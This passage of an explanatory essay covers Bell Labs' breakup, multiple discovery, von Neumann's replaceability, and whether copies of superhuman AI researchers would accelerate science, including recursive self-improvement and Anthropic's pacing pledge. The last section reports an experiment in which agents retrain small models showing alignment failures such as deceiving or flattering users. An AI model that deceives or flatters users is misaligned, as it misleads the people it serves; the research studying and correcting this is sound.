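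The 19% rise is about 1,065 extra patents a year, ten times the number that Bell lost. Companies that had patented before 1981 produced 63% of the increase. Inventors tried a wider range of approaches, and their patents cited Bell's less often. Telecommunications companies outside Bell raised their research spending from about 4% to 6% of sales, so the extra patents probably weren't just the result of companies becoming more willing to file them. Leaving out software and data patents, whose legal rules had recently changed, reduces the estimate only to 16%.

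As with the émigré chemists' fields, some of the 19% may come from inventors who switched from neighbouring technologies, so the country as a whole may have gained less. Bell's own fall of 24% is also uncertain. The government dropped a similar case against IBM on the day AT&T settled, and if this freed IBM to patent more, the synthetic Bell would have grown for a reason unrelated to Bell's breakup.

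Before the breakup, AT&T sometimes held inventions back. Schnitzer and Watzinger describe an answering machine that Bell Labs developed in 1934 and AT&T kept secret because managers feared people would make fewer calls. A monopoly can wait decades for a result, but it has little reason to sell a product that competes with its own service. Bell's best patents after 1982 may have benefited from pressure to put ideas into use.

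Watzinger and Schnitzer's study does not prove that Bell Labs never needed the monopoly. At first Bell Labs kept most of its staff and equipment, and AT&T's yearly spending on research and development rose from about $2 billion at the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988. Highly cited patents are also much more common than inventions as important as the transistor. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that four later Nobel prizes honoured work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990, but one was for the fractional quantum Hall effect, an unexpected behaviour of electrons that researchers there found in 1982, before the new arrangement began. The study ends in 1990, too early to show what happened to research that takes twenty years.

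### Small organizations and the decline of company laboratories

Bell Labs was very large, but its size may not explain its success. *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science* (Hollingsworth, 2002) describes case studies of major discoveries in biology and medicine at about 200 research organizations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. Hollingsworth defined a major discovery mainly as one that won, or nearly won, a leading prize. Rockefeller University in New York, which was relatively small, had the most.

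Places that repeatedly made such discoveries tended to be independent and able to change direction quickly. Their scientists came from several fields and talked to one another often, and their leaders could criticize work severely without discouraging the people who did it. Hollingsworth also studied organizations that had excellent reputations but rarely made major discoveries, which makes his list better evidence than Bennis and Biederman's. Even so, a researcher who already knows which institutions succeeded may be quicker to see good communication in them.

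Bell's solid-state group, with its 20 to 30 scientists from several fields, fits this description well. Bell's thousands of other employees mattered most before and after the discovery, for work such as making pure crystals or turning a fragile device into a product. Medical researchers can often rely on hospitals and drug companies for that later work, so a small medical institute may need less support from a larger organization than the transistor group did.

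Bell Labs declined gradually after the 1984 breakup. In 1996 AT&T split again and most of the laboratory went to a new equipment maker, Lucent, which could not afford the old level of research. Noll says that many good scientists left, often for universities. What remains now belongs to the Finnish company Nokia. The breakup cannot be the whole reason for the decline, because companies that had faced no breakup also gave up famous laboratories. General Electric bought the electronics company RCA in 1986 and soon gave away its Princeton laboratory, and in 2002 Xerox made its Palo Alto research centre a separate business.

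Kelly had thought that any company with at least 50 professional staff could profit by putting a tenth of them into basic research. Nelson argued, more cautiously, that nobody can predict which products a scientific discovery will improve, so only a company with a wide range of products can expect to use the results. AT&T could count on using a better amplifier or cable because it ran almost the whole network and had no serious competitor, a position few companies have been in since.

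## What would have been missing without John von Neumann?

If Bell Labs had not made a transistor, other inventors would probably have done so within a year or two. That delay is a rough measure of what the laboratory added. We can estimate what von Neumann added in the same way, by asking who else was close to each of his contributions and how much longer they would have needed.

John von Neumann suits this test because he worked on many subjects. He moved from Europe to Princeton in 1930 and soon became one of the first professors at the Institute for Advanced Study, where he stayed until he died in 1957, aged 53. He made important contributions to logic, quantum theory, economics, computing and weapons research. In nearly all of these fields, somebody else was working on a similar idea.

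### How often do two people make the same discovery?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* gives the total as 148. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists, and that no single inventor is essential. Robert Merton went further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which means that a discovery with only one discoverer is the exception that needs explaining. He pointed to the English scientist Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished. Later scientists made the same discoveries without knowing about his.

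Such lists show that duplication happens, but they leave out the discoveries that nobody duplicated. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count both kinds. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but the survey implied that this happened to only about 2.5% of projects. A later study of protein structures found that separate teams had worked on the same one in 2.9% of cases.

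Clancy uses these figures to estimate how long a missed discovery would stay missing. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of making it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will make it within 20 years (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). Important problems attract more people, which raises the annual chance. At 10% a year, the chance that the discovery is still missing after 20 years falls to 12%. The ideas most likely to stay missing are those whose importance becomes clear only after they are discovered, because few people are looking for them.

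Merton (1963) admitted another weakness in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they cannot tell how many able people must work on it before a solution becomes likely.

In *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), Li, Lin and Wu tried to test Merton's claim on a large scale. They took 12,564 highly cited papers that seemed to have displaced earlier work, using the same measure that Wu, Wang and Evans had applied to large and small teams. They counted two papers as versions of one breakthrough if both had the same most-cited reference. They conclude that breakthroughs usually come in multiples, but the test is loose. One of their pairs is Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, whose 1936 papers both built on the logician Kurt Gödel's work. Church and Turing reached equivalent conclusions,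 but only Turing did so by describing an imaginary machine, which later mattered a great deal to computing.

Li and colleagues also found that multiples are very unevenly distributed, with a few ideas having many discoverers. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to any one of von Neumann's results, and we have to look at what his rivals had done.

### The minimax theorem

In December 1926 von Neumann, then 22, gave a talk in Göttingen about games of strategy. The paper that followed in 1928 contained the minimax theorem, which covers any two-player game in which each player has a finite number of strategies and one player's gain is always the other's loss.

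Matching pennies is a simple example. Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin at the same time. Ann wins a penny if the sides match, and Ben wins a penny if they differ. If Ann always shows heads, Ben will notice and always show tails. Any fixed choice by either player loses to an opponent who can predict it.

Now let them choose at random. If Ann shows heads with probability p and Ben with probability q, Ann's average gain per round is

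E(p, q) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If Ann sets p to one half, her average is zero whatever Ben does. If Ben sets q to one half, her average is zero whatever she does. The most that Ann can guarantee herself therefore equals the least to which Ben can hold her. Von Neumann proved that the two amounts are equal in every game of this kind:

max over p of (min over q of E) = min over q of (max over p of E).

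The answer is often less obvious. Suppose Ann and Ben each show one side of a penny. Ann wins three pennies if both show heads and one if both show tails, but pays two if they differ. The game favors Ben, although it looks fair. If he shows heads at random three-eighths of the time, Ann loses an eighth of a penny per round on average, whatever she does.

### Borel's earlier papers

The French mathematician Émile Borel had published notes on the same problem from 1921. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) describes his work on it. Borel already had the idea of choosing at random between strategies. He considered only symmetric games, such as rock, paper, scissors, and asked whether a player could always find a mixture that would not lose on average. He showed that the answer was yes for three strategies in 1921 and for five in 1923. He thought it would probably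 be yes for seven but no for larger numbers. In 1926 he left the question open.

Von Neumann seems to have worked independently of Borel. He said he learned of Borel's notes only while correcting the printer's proofs of his own paper. Kjeldsen finds this convincing because von Neumann sent the manuscript to the journal in July 1927 but did not announce the result in Paris until May 1928, which suggests that he had only just found out he had a rival there.

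Borel lost interest after 1928, so he probably would not have proved the general theorem. His colleague Jean Ville published a much simpler proof in 1938, using the algebra of linear inequalities. Ville knew what to prove because von Neumann had already proved it, so we cannot assume that he would have found the theorem in 1938 without that earlier proof.

In 1953 the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet had Borel's notes translated and called Borel the initiator of game theory. Fréchet said that von Neumann's minimax theorem was not very important because it followed easily from results on linear inequalities proved before 1928. Von Neumann was furious. He accepted that Borel had introduced mixed strategies first but replied that there could be no theory of games without the theorem, which Borel had doubted.

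An earlier or equivalent result, like those Fréchet pointed to, does not show that a field would have started without the person who got it going. Mathematicians had the necessary tools for years before anyone used them to solve games. Kjeldsen gives a similar case from a later period. In 1939 a student named William Karush proved a theorem about finding the best solution under constraints, but it was not published. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker proved a similar theorem in 1950, and it started a new branch of mathematics because by then people had a use for it.

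### Morgenstern and the 1944 book

Von Neumann published nothing more on games for 16 years. Then in 1944 he and Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who had settled in Princeton, published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Economists had mostly assumed that each buyer or seller faced fixed market prices. The book treated buyers and sellers as players who must allow for one another's decisions, and it extended the theory to games with three or more players, where some players can form alliances.

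Von Neumann supplied most of the mathematics. Morgenstern had worried since the 1920s about how people can plan when each one's best choice depends on what the others expect, and he persuaded von Neumann to write for economists. Morgenstern also came across Ville's proof while browsing in the Institute's library. He wrote in his diary for Christmas Eve 1941 that von Neumann had not known of it and was now finding simpler proofs himself. The book's proof follows Ville's approach, so Borel's circle contributed to it after all.

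The book also showed that if a person's choices between gambles obey a few consistency rules, one can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had developed a similar theory in 1926, but economists almost entirely ignored it until after 1944. This supports another of Merton's points, that a discovery may have to be made more than once before other scientists take it up.

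Von Neumann would probably have been hardest to replace in game theory. Morgenstern brought the economic question but lacked the mathematics to answer it, and Borel and Ville, who had the mathematics, took little interest in economics. John Nash, whose 1950 work on games is now more widely used than von Neumann's, learned the subject as a student at Princeton from people working on problems raised by von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Without von Neumann, economists might have waited ten years or more for a general theory, but there is no rival theory whose date would let us check this estimate.

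### Who invented the stored-program computer?

In the summer of 1944 Herman Goldstine, an army officer and mathematician, met von Neumann on a railway platform in Maryland and told him about the ENIAC, an electronic calculator that John Mauchly and Presper Eckert were building at the University of Pennsylvania. It was extremely fast, but its operators had to set switches and plug in cables for each new problem, which could take days. Von Neumann needed fast calculations for Los Alamos and soon became a consultant to the ENIAC group.

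The group was already planning a successor, the EDVAC. Eckert had worked on radar, where engineers stored signals as pulses of sound travelling through a tube of mercury, and he saw that such tubes could hold numbers far more cheaply than electronic valves. The machine could also keep its instructions in the same memory as its numbers, so it could load a new program as quickly as new data and change its own instructions as it worked. Almost all later computers use this arrangement, known as the stored program.

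In June 1945 von Neumann wrote up the design in the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*. He divided the machine into units for arithmetic, control, memory, input and output, and explained how they would work together, but did not describe the circuits in detail. Goldstine sent out copies with only von Neumann's name on them.

Eckert and Mauchly said for the rest of their lives that von Neumann had only put the group's ideas into the language of logic. The dates partly support them. In January 1944, months before von Neumann heard of the project, Eckert described a calculator that would store information on magnetic disks, and mentioned controlling the machine in the same way. But no document before von Neumann's sets out the whole design, and Goldstine credited him with its logical structure. Von Neumann also wrote a program for the planned machine in 1945 to test whether its instructions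 were adequate. The ideas took shape in meetings, and probably nobody could have divided the credit precisely even at the time.

In 1947 army lawyers decided that circulating the *First Draft* counted as publication, which prevented Eckert and Mauchly from patenting its ideas. A federal judge struck down their ENIAC patent in 1973, partly for the same reason.

Alan Turing came to the idea from another direction. The imaginary machine in his 1936 paper reads a description of any other machine from a tape and then imitates it, using the same tape for its own calculations. Von Neumann knew the paper and in 1938 had offered Turing a job as his assistant. Stanley Frankel, a Los Alamos physicist, later recalled that von Neumann had urged him to study the paper and had credited Turing with the basic idea. In late 1945 Turing designed a computer called the ACE for the National Physical Laboratory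 near London. He had read the *First Draft* and referred his readers to it, but his own report covered circuits and cost in much more detail.

British teams were the first to get such machines working. In June 1948, Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn ran a program on a small experimental computer at the University of Manchester, using a form of memory they had invented. Max Newman, who had run the Colossus machines during the war, had brought the project to Manchester. At Cambridge, Maurice Wilkes finished the EDSAC in May 1949 and put it to regular use. He had borrowed the *First Draft* for one night in 1946 and then attended a summer course in Pennsylvania where Eckert and Mauchly lectured. A small version of Turing's ACE followed in 1950.

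The stored-program design would probably have appeared within a year without von Neumann, either from Eckert and Mauchly or from Turing. But his draft may have saved more time by spreading the idea. Eckert and Mauchly left the university in 1946 to start a company and wanted patents, so they had good reason to keep details private. Turing's report went to a small committee. Von Neumann then built a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study and gave away the plans, and universities, government laboratories and IBM built machines based on them. As with Bell's patents after 1956, free access probably sped up work elsewhere. Without him, computers could plausibly have spread one or two years later, but this is a guess.

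### Shock waves and implosion

Von Neumann became an expert on shock waves, which are sudden jumps in pressure that travel faster than sound, before he worked on the atomic bomb. In 1942 he worked out the structure of the wave inside a detonating explosive. The Soviet physicist Yakov Zel'dovich had already published the same model in 1940, and Werner Döring published it in Germany in 1943. The three men worked in countries at war and didn't know of one another's results, so this is a clear case of multiple discovery. Physicists now name the model after all three.

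American physicists were also studying shock waves without him. Hawkins and colleagues record that participants at the conference Oppenheimer called at Berkeley in summer 1942 discussed the shock wave from an atomic explosion, using work by Hans Bethe and John Van Vleck.

His advice on implosion was harder to replace. When he visited Los Alamos in the autumn of 1943, he argued for a much more powerful implosion than Seth Neddermeyer's small group had planned, and Oppenheimer then assigned more people to the work. James Tuck, a physicist in the British group, suggested a way to make the explosion press inward evenly, and von Neumann helped with the theory. George Kistiakowsky's explosives division then made the idea work reliably.

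Without von Neumann, Los Alamos would still have had to switch to implosion in July 1944, when measurements ruled out the plutonium gun, but it would have started with fewer people and less theory. His visit came about nine months before that decision, so he saved at most that much time in this way. He probably saved less, because most of the experiments came after the switch and Bethe could have worked out much of the theory. The delay would have affected only the plutonium bomb.

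### Second to Gödel

In September 1930 Kurt Gödel, then 24, told a conference in Königsberg that he had found a limit to mathematical proof. If a system of axioms is consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some true statements about numbers cannot be proved within it. Von Neumann was one of the few people there who grasped what he meant, and he questioned Gödel after the session.

On 20 November von Neumann wrote to Gödel with a further result, that such a system cannot prove its own consistency either. This ruined Hilbert's plan, which von Neumann himself had worked on, to secure mathematics through consistency proofs. But Gödel had already announced this second theorem in an abstract in October, and a journal had received his full paper three days before von Neumann wrote. Von Neumann replied that he would not publish.

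Gödel's incompleteness theorems would have been the same without von Neumann. Without Gödel, von Neumann might have published the second theorem, but only if someone else had given him the first, since he had been trying to prove consistency, not to show that such a proof was impossible. After learning of the first theorem, he derived the second, which Gödel had also found, in about ten weeks.

### Did he mainly carry ideas between fields?

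Much of the evidence fits the view that von Neumann's main effect was to move ideas from one field to another. He applied a mathematician's methods to economics, brought the calculating problems of Los Alamos to the people building computers, and used the language of logic to describe their machine. In 1947 George Dantzig, who was planning supplies for the US Air Force, asked him how to choose the cheapest plan under many constraints. By Dantzig's account, von Neumann had never seen the problem but lectured him on its theory for over an hour, because he suspected that it was equivalent to a two-person game. Few of the other people who had worked on either subject knew both.

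Kjeldsen's history shows that even von Neumann was sometimes slow to see connections between problems. He presented a mathematical model of a growing economy in 1932 but took several years to notice that it had the same structure as his work on games. In his published account of 1937, he remarked that the model's solution was "oddly connected" with the theory of games. He made the link to Ville's simpler algebra only after Morgenstern took a book off a shelf and found Ville's work in it.

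The view also leaves out some of his best mathematics. From 1929 he studied families of operators, the infinite tables of numbers that physicists had begun to use in quantum mechanics. In the 1930s he and Francis Murray showed that these families include types nobody had expected. Physics had suggested the subject, but the discoveries were new mathematics rather than ideas imported from another field. The closest rivals were Israel Gelfand and Mark Naimark in Moscow, who published a related theory in 1943.

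Carrying ideas between fields is easier to replace than proving new theorems, because someone else could have told economists about an existing theorem, but a theorem nobody else is looking for may go unproved for decades. Carrying ideas between fields probably explains von Neumann's effect on computing better than his effect on game theory, where he had to prove the theorem before he could take it to economists.

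The table lists the likely delays. "Dates" means a rival's dated work settles the question, and "judgement" means the figure is an estimate that a historian could reasonably dispute.

| Contribution | Closest rivals | How far they had got | Likely delay without him | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax theorem, 1928 | Borel, Ville | Borel had proved small cases and doubted the rest | 5 to 15 years | Judgement |
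| Game theory in economics, 1944 | Morgenstern | Had the question, lacked the mathematics | 10 years or more | Judgement |
| Operator theory, from 1929 | Gelfand, Naimark | Related theory in 1943 | About 10 years | Judgement |
| Stored-program design, 1945 | Eckert, Mauchly, Turing | Most of the parts | Under a year, plus 1 or 2 years for the idea to spread | Judgement |
| Stronger case for implosion, 1943 | Neddermeyer, Tuck, Kistiakowsky | Had the basic idea and the practical skill | A few months, at most about nine | Judgement |
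| Detonation model, 1942 | Zel'dovich, Döring | Complete | None | Dates |
| Gödel's second theorem, 1930 | Gödel | Complete and submitted | None | Dates |

The table names 14 rivals, and none appears in more than one row. Merton thought this pattern distinguished a genius. In his view, other people would eventually have made all of a genius's discoveries, but it would have taken many people to do so.

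## Would many superhuman AI researchers working together repeat these results?

Exceptional scientists like von Neumann cannot be copied, but a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers allow. If these systems become better at research than the best scientists, one company could have more research ability than Göttingen, Los Alamos and Bell Labs combined.

The best-known name for this idea, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", comes from Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he described an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. The machines that trained it could run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he asked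 readers to picture a literal country of 50 million geniuses appearing around 2027. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he expects the AI version within a year or two.

Together with the history of the famous groups, the idea gives an argument that many people find persuasive:

1. Small groups of exceptional people achieved great things.
2. Their ability was the main cause.
3. AI systems could supply far more of that ability, because companies can copy them and run them fast.
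4. Science would therefore advance extremely fast.

Small groups did achieve great things, although people remember the ones that succeeded. We can't determine from history whether AI will supply ability like theirs. The argument that AI researchers would repeat these results is weakest where it treats ability as the main cause. The groups also needed other inputs besides ability, and extra ability speeds up a project only while thinking is the bottleneck.

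### Where thinking set the pace

The speed of progress in quantum mechanics in 1925 depended on thinking, because the measurements already existed. Heisenberg, Born and Jordan took about five months to get from the first idea to a complete theory. Fast copies of an equally able AI might have done it in days. They might also have found the theory before 1925, but nobody can say how much earlier, because the evidence against the older model of the atom built up gradually.

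At Bletchley Park in 1941, a shortage of clerks and typists was holding up the mathematicians' results. AI copies could do the mathematicians' work and most of the clerks' work, so this case supports the AI argument better than it seems to. But AI copies could not have replaced the bombes, which were too slow for the four-rotor Enigma that the Atlantic U-boats adopted in 1942.

By late 1944 the date of the uranium bomb depended on how fast factories could separate uranium, so more physicists, human or artificial, could have brought it forward only by finding a faster method of separation.

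### How much time faster thinking saves

The gain depends on the share of a project's time that goes on thinking. Call that share s, and suppose AI makes the thinking k times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied the same reasoning in the 1960s to adding processors to a computer. If a project takes 100 weeks and half of that time is spent thinking, then thinking 100 times as fast cuts those 50 weeks to half a week. The other 50 weeks remain, so the project finishes only about twice as fast.

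| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A project's budget is a poor guide to s, because shares of money are not shares of time. Los Alamos and the project's other laboratories received about 8% of the Manhattan Project's spending. If s were 0.08, instant thinking would have sped up the project by a factor of only 1.09 and saved about six months. Measured by the calendar, s looks much larger. Chemists split the uranium atom about 80 months before Hiroshima, and the American industrial programme began roughly halfway through that time. If everything before the industrial programme had been thinking, a country of geniuses could have halved the wait. The true saving is smaller, because some of those early months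 went on experiments and some were lost while reports lay in a safe, but the thinking still took years.

The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. When they overlap, as the design of the plutonium bomb and the production of plutonium did, speeding up only one of them may save very little time.

### Could AI shorten the slow steps?

Amodei does not think a country of geniuses would transform the world in days. He names five limits on what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics, giving the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains nothing from more pilots. But he thinks intelligence will find ways around most of these limits over time.

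One way around a slow step is to redesign it, as Turing did when his method made it practical to search for Enigma settings by machine. A step that seems to need more machinery may instead need a new idea. Uranium separation might have been such a case, since better physicists might have told the Americans sooner which of their three methods to back, though someone would still have had to build the plant.

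Simulation could replace some experiments on systems whose rules scientists already know. When they don't know the rules, they have to use trial and error, as Los Alamos did with implosion. Simulating a living cell poses the same problem on a larger scale.

AI could also direct people. Amodei compares this to a senior scientist telling students which experiments to run. It would remove the need for robots, but human labour would become the slow step in some fields. The Manhattan Project needed a government at war to assemble its workforce.

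Amodei expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but doubts that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year. These views are consistent because some experiments must follow others. If a drug needs five year-long rounds of tests, one after another, adding researchers can't shorten the testing to less than five years, but enough researchers could develop hundreds of drugs at once. The speed-up formula describes only the time that one project takes, so it understates what a very large workforce could do across many projects.

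He gives three reasons to think that a lack of ability limits progress in biology. First, a small number of people make the major discoveries, and often the same people make several. Second, many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Third, successful projects often had little money.

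These are good reasons, but each has another possible explanation. Repeated success may partly reflect the funding and students that early success attracts. Discoveries that could have come earlier look obvious afterwards, and nobody lists the equally promising ideas from the 1980s that led nowhere. Cheap projects that succeeded are also easier to remember than cheap ones that failed. CRISPR is still strong evidence for him, because the idea was apparently what biologists lacked for 25 years.

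Other critics think people and institutions will slow AI more than Amodei expects. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), an economics blog post, agrees with much of his essay but predicts slower progress because human imperfections and legal constraints will be greater obstacles. Many past cases support this view. For example, commanders on Saipan left radar in its crates, and AT&T kept an answering machine secret.

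Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from making useful products and from people adopting those products. They argue that even if the methods improve very fast, organizations change at a human pace. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to rearrange whole buildings around them. This argument is strong for the economy but weaker for research that needs neither customers nor permission, such as mathematics.

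### How AI copies would differ from a group of scientists

The famous groups depended on recruiting, which was slow and often a matter of luck. Rutherford got his scholarship only because a chemist had turned it down. A company with one excellent AI researcher would only need to copy it, and every copy would start with all of its training. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AIs that never sleep. Rivals hired away the Göttingen trio within a few years, but they couldn't hire away a company's AI researchers.

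Unlike hiring a scientist, copying an AI researcher takes nobody from another laboratory. But each copy uses computing power, and if the company's supply is fixed, that power cannot also run experiments. The situation then resembles American mathematics in the 1990s, when Soviet newcomers competed for a fixed number of posts.

AI copies could communicate much faster than people. Amodei estimated in 2024 that AI systems could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. One copy could pass its complete notes to all the others, whereas Los Alamos relied on a weekly meeting. But they would still need some organization. A thousand researchers form about 500,000 pairs and a million form 500 billion, so each copy could follow only a tiny part of what the others were doing.

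The greatest weakness of superhuman AI researchers may be that copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes. If ten reviewers each have an even chance of noticing an error, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times if they judge independently, but half the time if they think identically. Adding more identical reviewers will not help. In the wartime graphite experiments, American chemists found the cause that the physicists had missed, and ten copies of the best physicist would probably have missed it too.

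Companies could reduce this risk by training copies for different specialities, as Amodei suggests, or by using systems from several developers. They could also give copies different starting points and have them work separately for a while. These measures would probably help, but a blind spot from the shared training might remain. Finding errors would then depend on experiments or formal proofs, which catch mistakes no matter who makes them. AI copies should therefore have the greatest advantage over human groups in mathematics and programming, where checking is quick.

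### Would AI speed up AI research?

AI research needs little besides thinking and computers, so many people expect it to be the first science to speed up. AI systems could discover how to build better AI systems, which could then make further discoveries, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei thought in 2024 that this would probably happen but would have a smaller effect than many imagined, because other factors would then limit progress.

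Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the strength of the loop. These nine economists start from algorithmic efficiency, which describes how little computing a company needs to train a system to a given level. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers to find better algorithms. They ask when this would make capabilities grow ever faster even if the number of people and computers stayed the same. The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than one:

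return to research × effort gained per point of capability × points gained from efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems. Past data suggest that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so the third quantity is 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

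Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI had multiplied their output by four. The company's systems had gained 16 points since early 2025, when it was doubtful that AI helped engineers, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). They think the engineers overestimated the gain, and conclude that progress is not yet sustaining itself. They add that the figure has been rising, because each new generation of AI has helped researchers more than the last.

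Better data from AI companies could reverse the conclusion drawn from comparing 9% with 15%. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, below their 9% estimate of the actual figure. But if AI had only doubled the engineers' output, the gain would be about 4% a point, which is below both thresholds.

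### The dispute over bottlenecks

Even if the loop becomes strong enough, a shortage of computing could stop it. Researchers test most new ideas in AI by training trial systems, which takes a great deal of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on the final training of its products. If thinking becomes a hundred times more plentiful and computing does not, progress would depend on how far thinking can replace computing.

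Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when two inputs work only in fixed proportions and higher when a surplus of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If thinking and computing start out equally important, then multiplying the thinking by k gives

speed-up = (½ · kʳ + ½)^(1/r),

where the elasticity is 1/(1 − r). With r = −1 this is exactly the speed-up formula for a project that is half thinking.

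| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up with 100 times the thinking | Most that unlimited thinking could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |

Whether the speed-up is modest or enormous therefore depends on small differences in the elasticity, and nobody knows its true value. Cunningham and colleagues report that two of their co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate it in 2025, with inconclusive results.

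Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in 2025, however, that a shortage of computing would probably not prevent a rapid acceleration in its early stages, because AI researchers could run smaller experiments and choose them more carefully. He also doubts that estimates from ordinary industries apply, because no industry's labour has ever grown so much faster than its equipment. Turing's bombe supports the idea that better thinking can reduce the need for machines, but the U-boat blackout of 1942 shows that it cannot always do so.

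Training can also run short of computing. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large systems than for small ones, about 2.5-fold a year against 1.5-fold. In an extreme version of this pattern, a better algorithm helps only a company with enough computing to use it. Capability then equals the amount of computing multiplied by either that amount or the algorithm's quality, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of computing, raising the quality from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing.

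AI may also help with only some parts of the work. If training a system involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such partial help to produce "growth spurts" that fade when the other part becomes the bottleneck. They also think an acceleration could stay narrow, with coding, mathematics and other easily checked work improving much faster than messier tasks in the wider economy.

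Success can bring in more of the scarce input, however. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computers. Similarly, a calculation on a few sheets of paper helped persuade two governments that factories for the atomic bomb were worth building. But those factories took years to finish, and companies cannot always build data centres where they want. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

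In a research note for METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, two of the nine economists write that the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their estimates very loose, so the 9% figure should not be very reassuring.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Amodei now thinks that AI progress is too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, and he asked companies to improve their systems more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he described self-improvement as "starting to happen" across the industry, though not yet without human involvement. He may not have changed his mind about biology, where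 experiments still take as long as before.

In November he followed it with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström ridiculed the offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He optimistically assumed that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement took off, in which case the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

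The wait is a deliberate bottleneck, so its effect depends on the speed of everything else. If a new model takes 90 days to develop, a 14-day wait adds about 16%. If AI cut the 90 days to nine, the wait would more than double the length of each cycle. Even then, Anthropic could train a new model about every three weeks, and its researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

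## What have groups of AI agents achieved in research so far?

AI companies and universities have put groups of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, to work on real research problems. None of these agents is the all-round genius that Amodei describes. They have done best where a computer can score the results, and much worse where a person has to judge whether the work is any good.

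### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic on ten "alignment failures", ways an AI model behaves badly, such as deceiving or flattering users. For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to correct a small model that showed it. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way of retraining the small model, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents shared their results and code on a forum, so each could build on the others' work.

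The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

A model that improves from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined these shares across the three to five tests for each failure using a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on one test and none on another scored zero.

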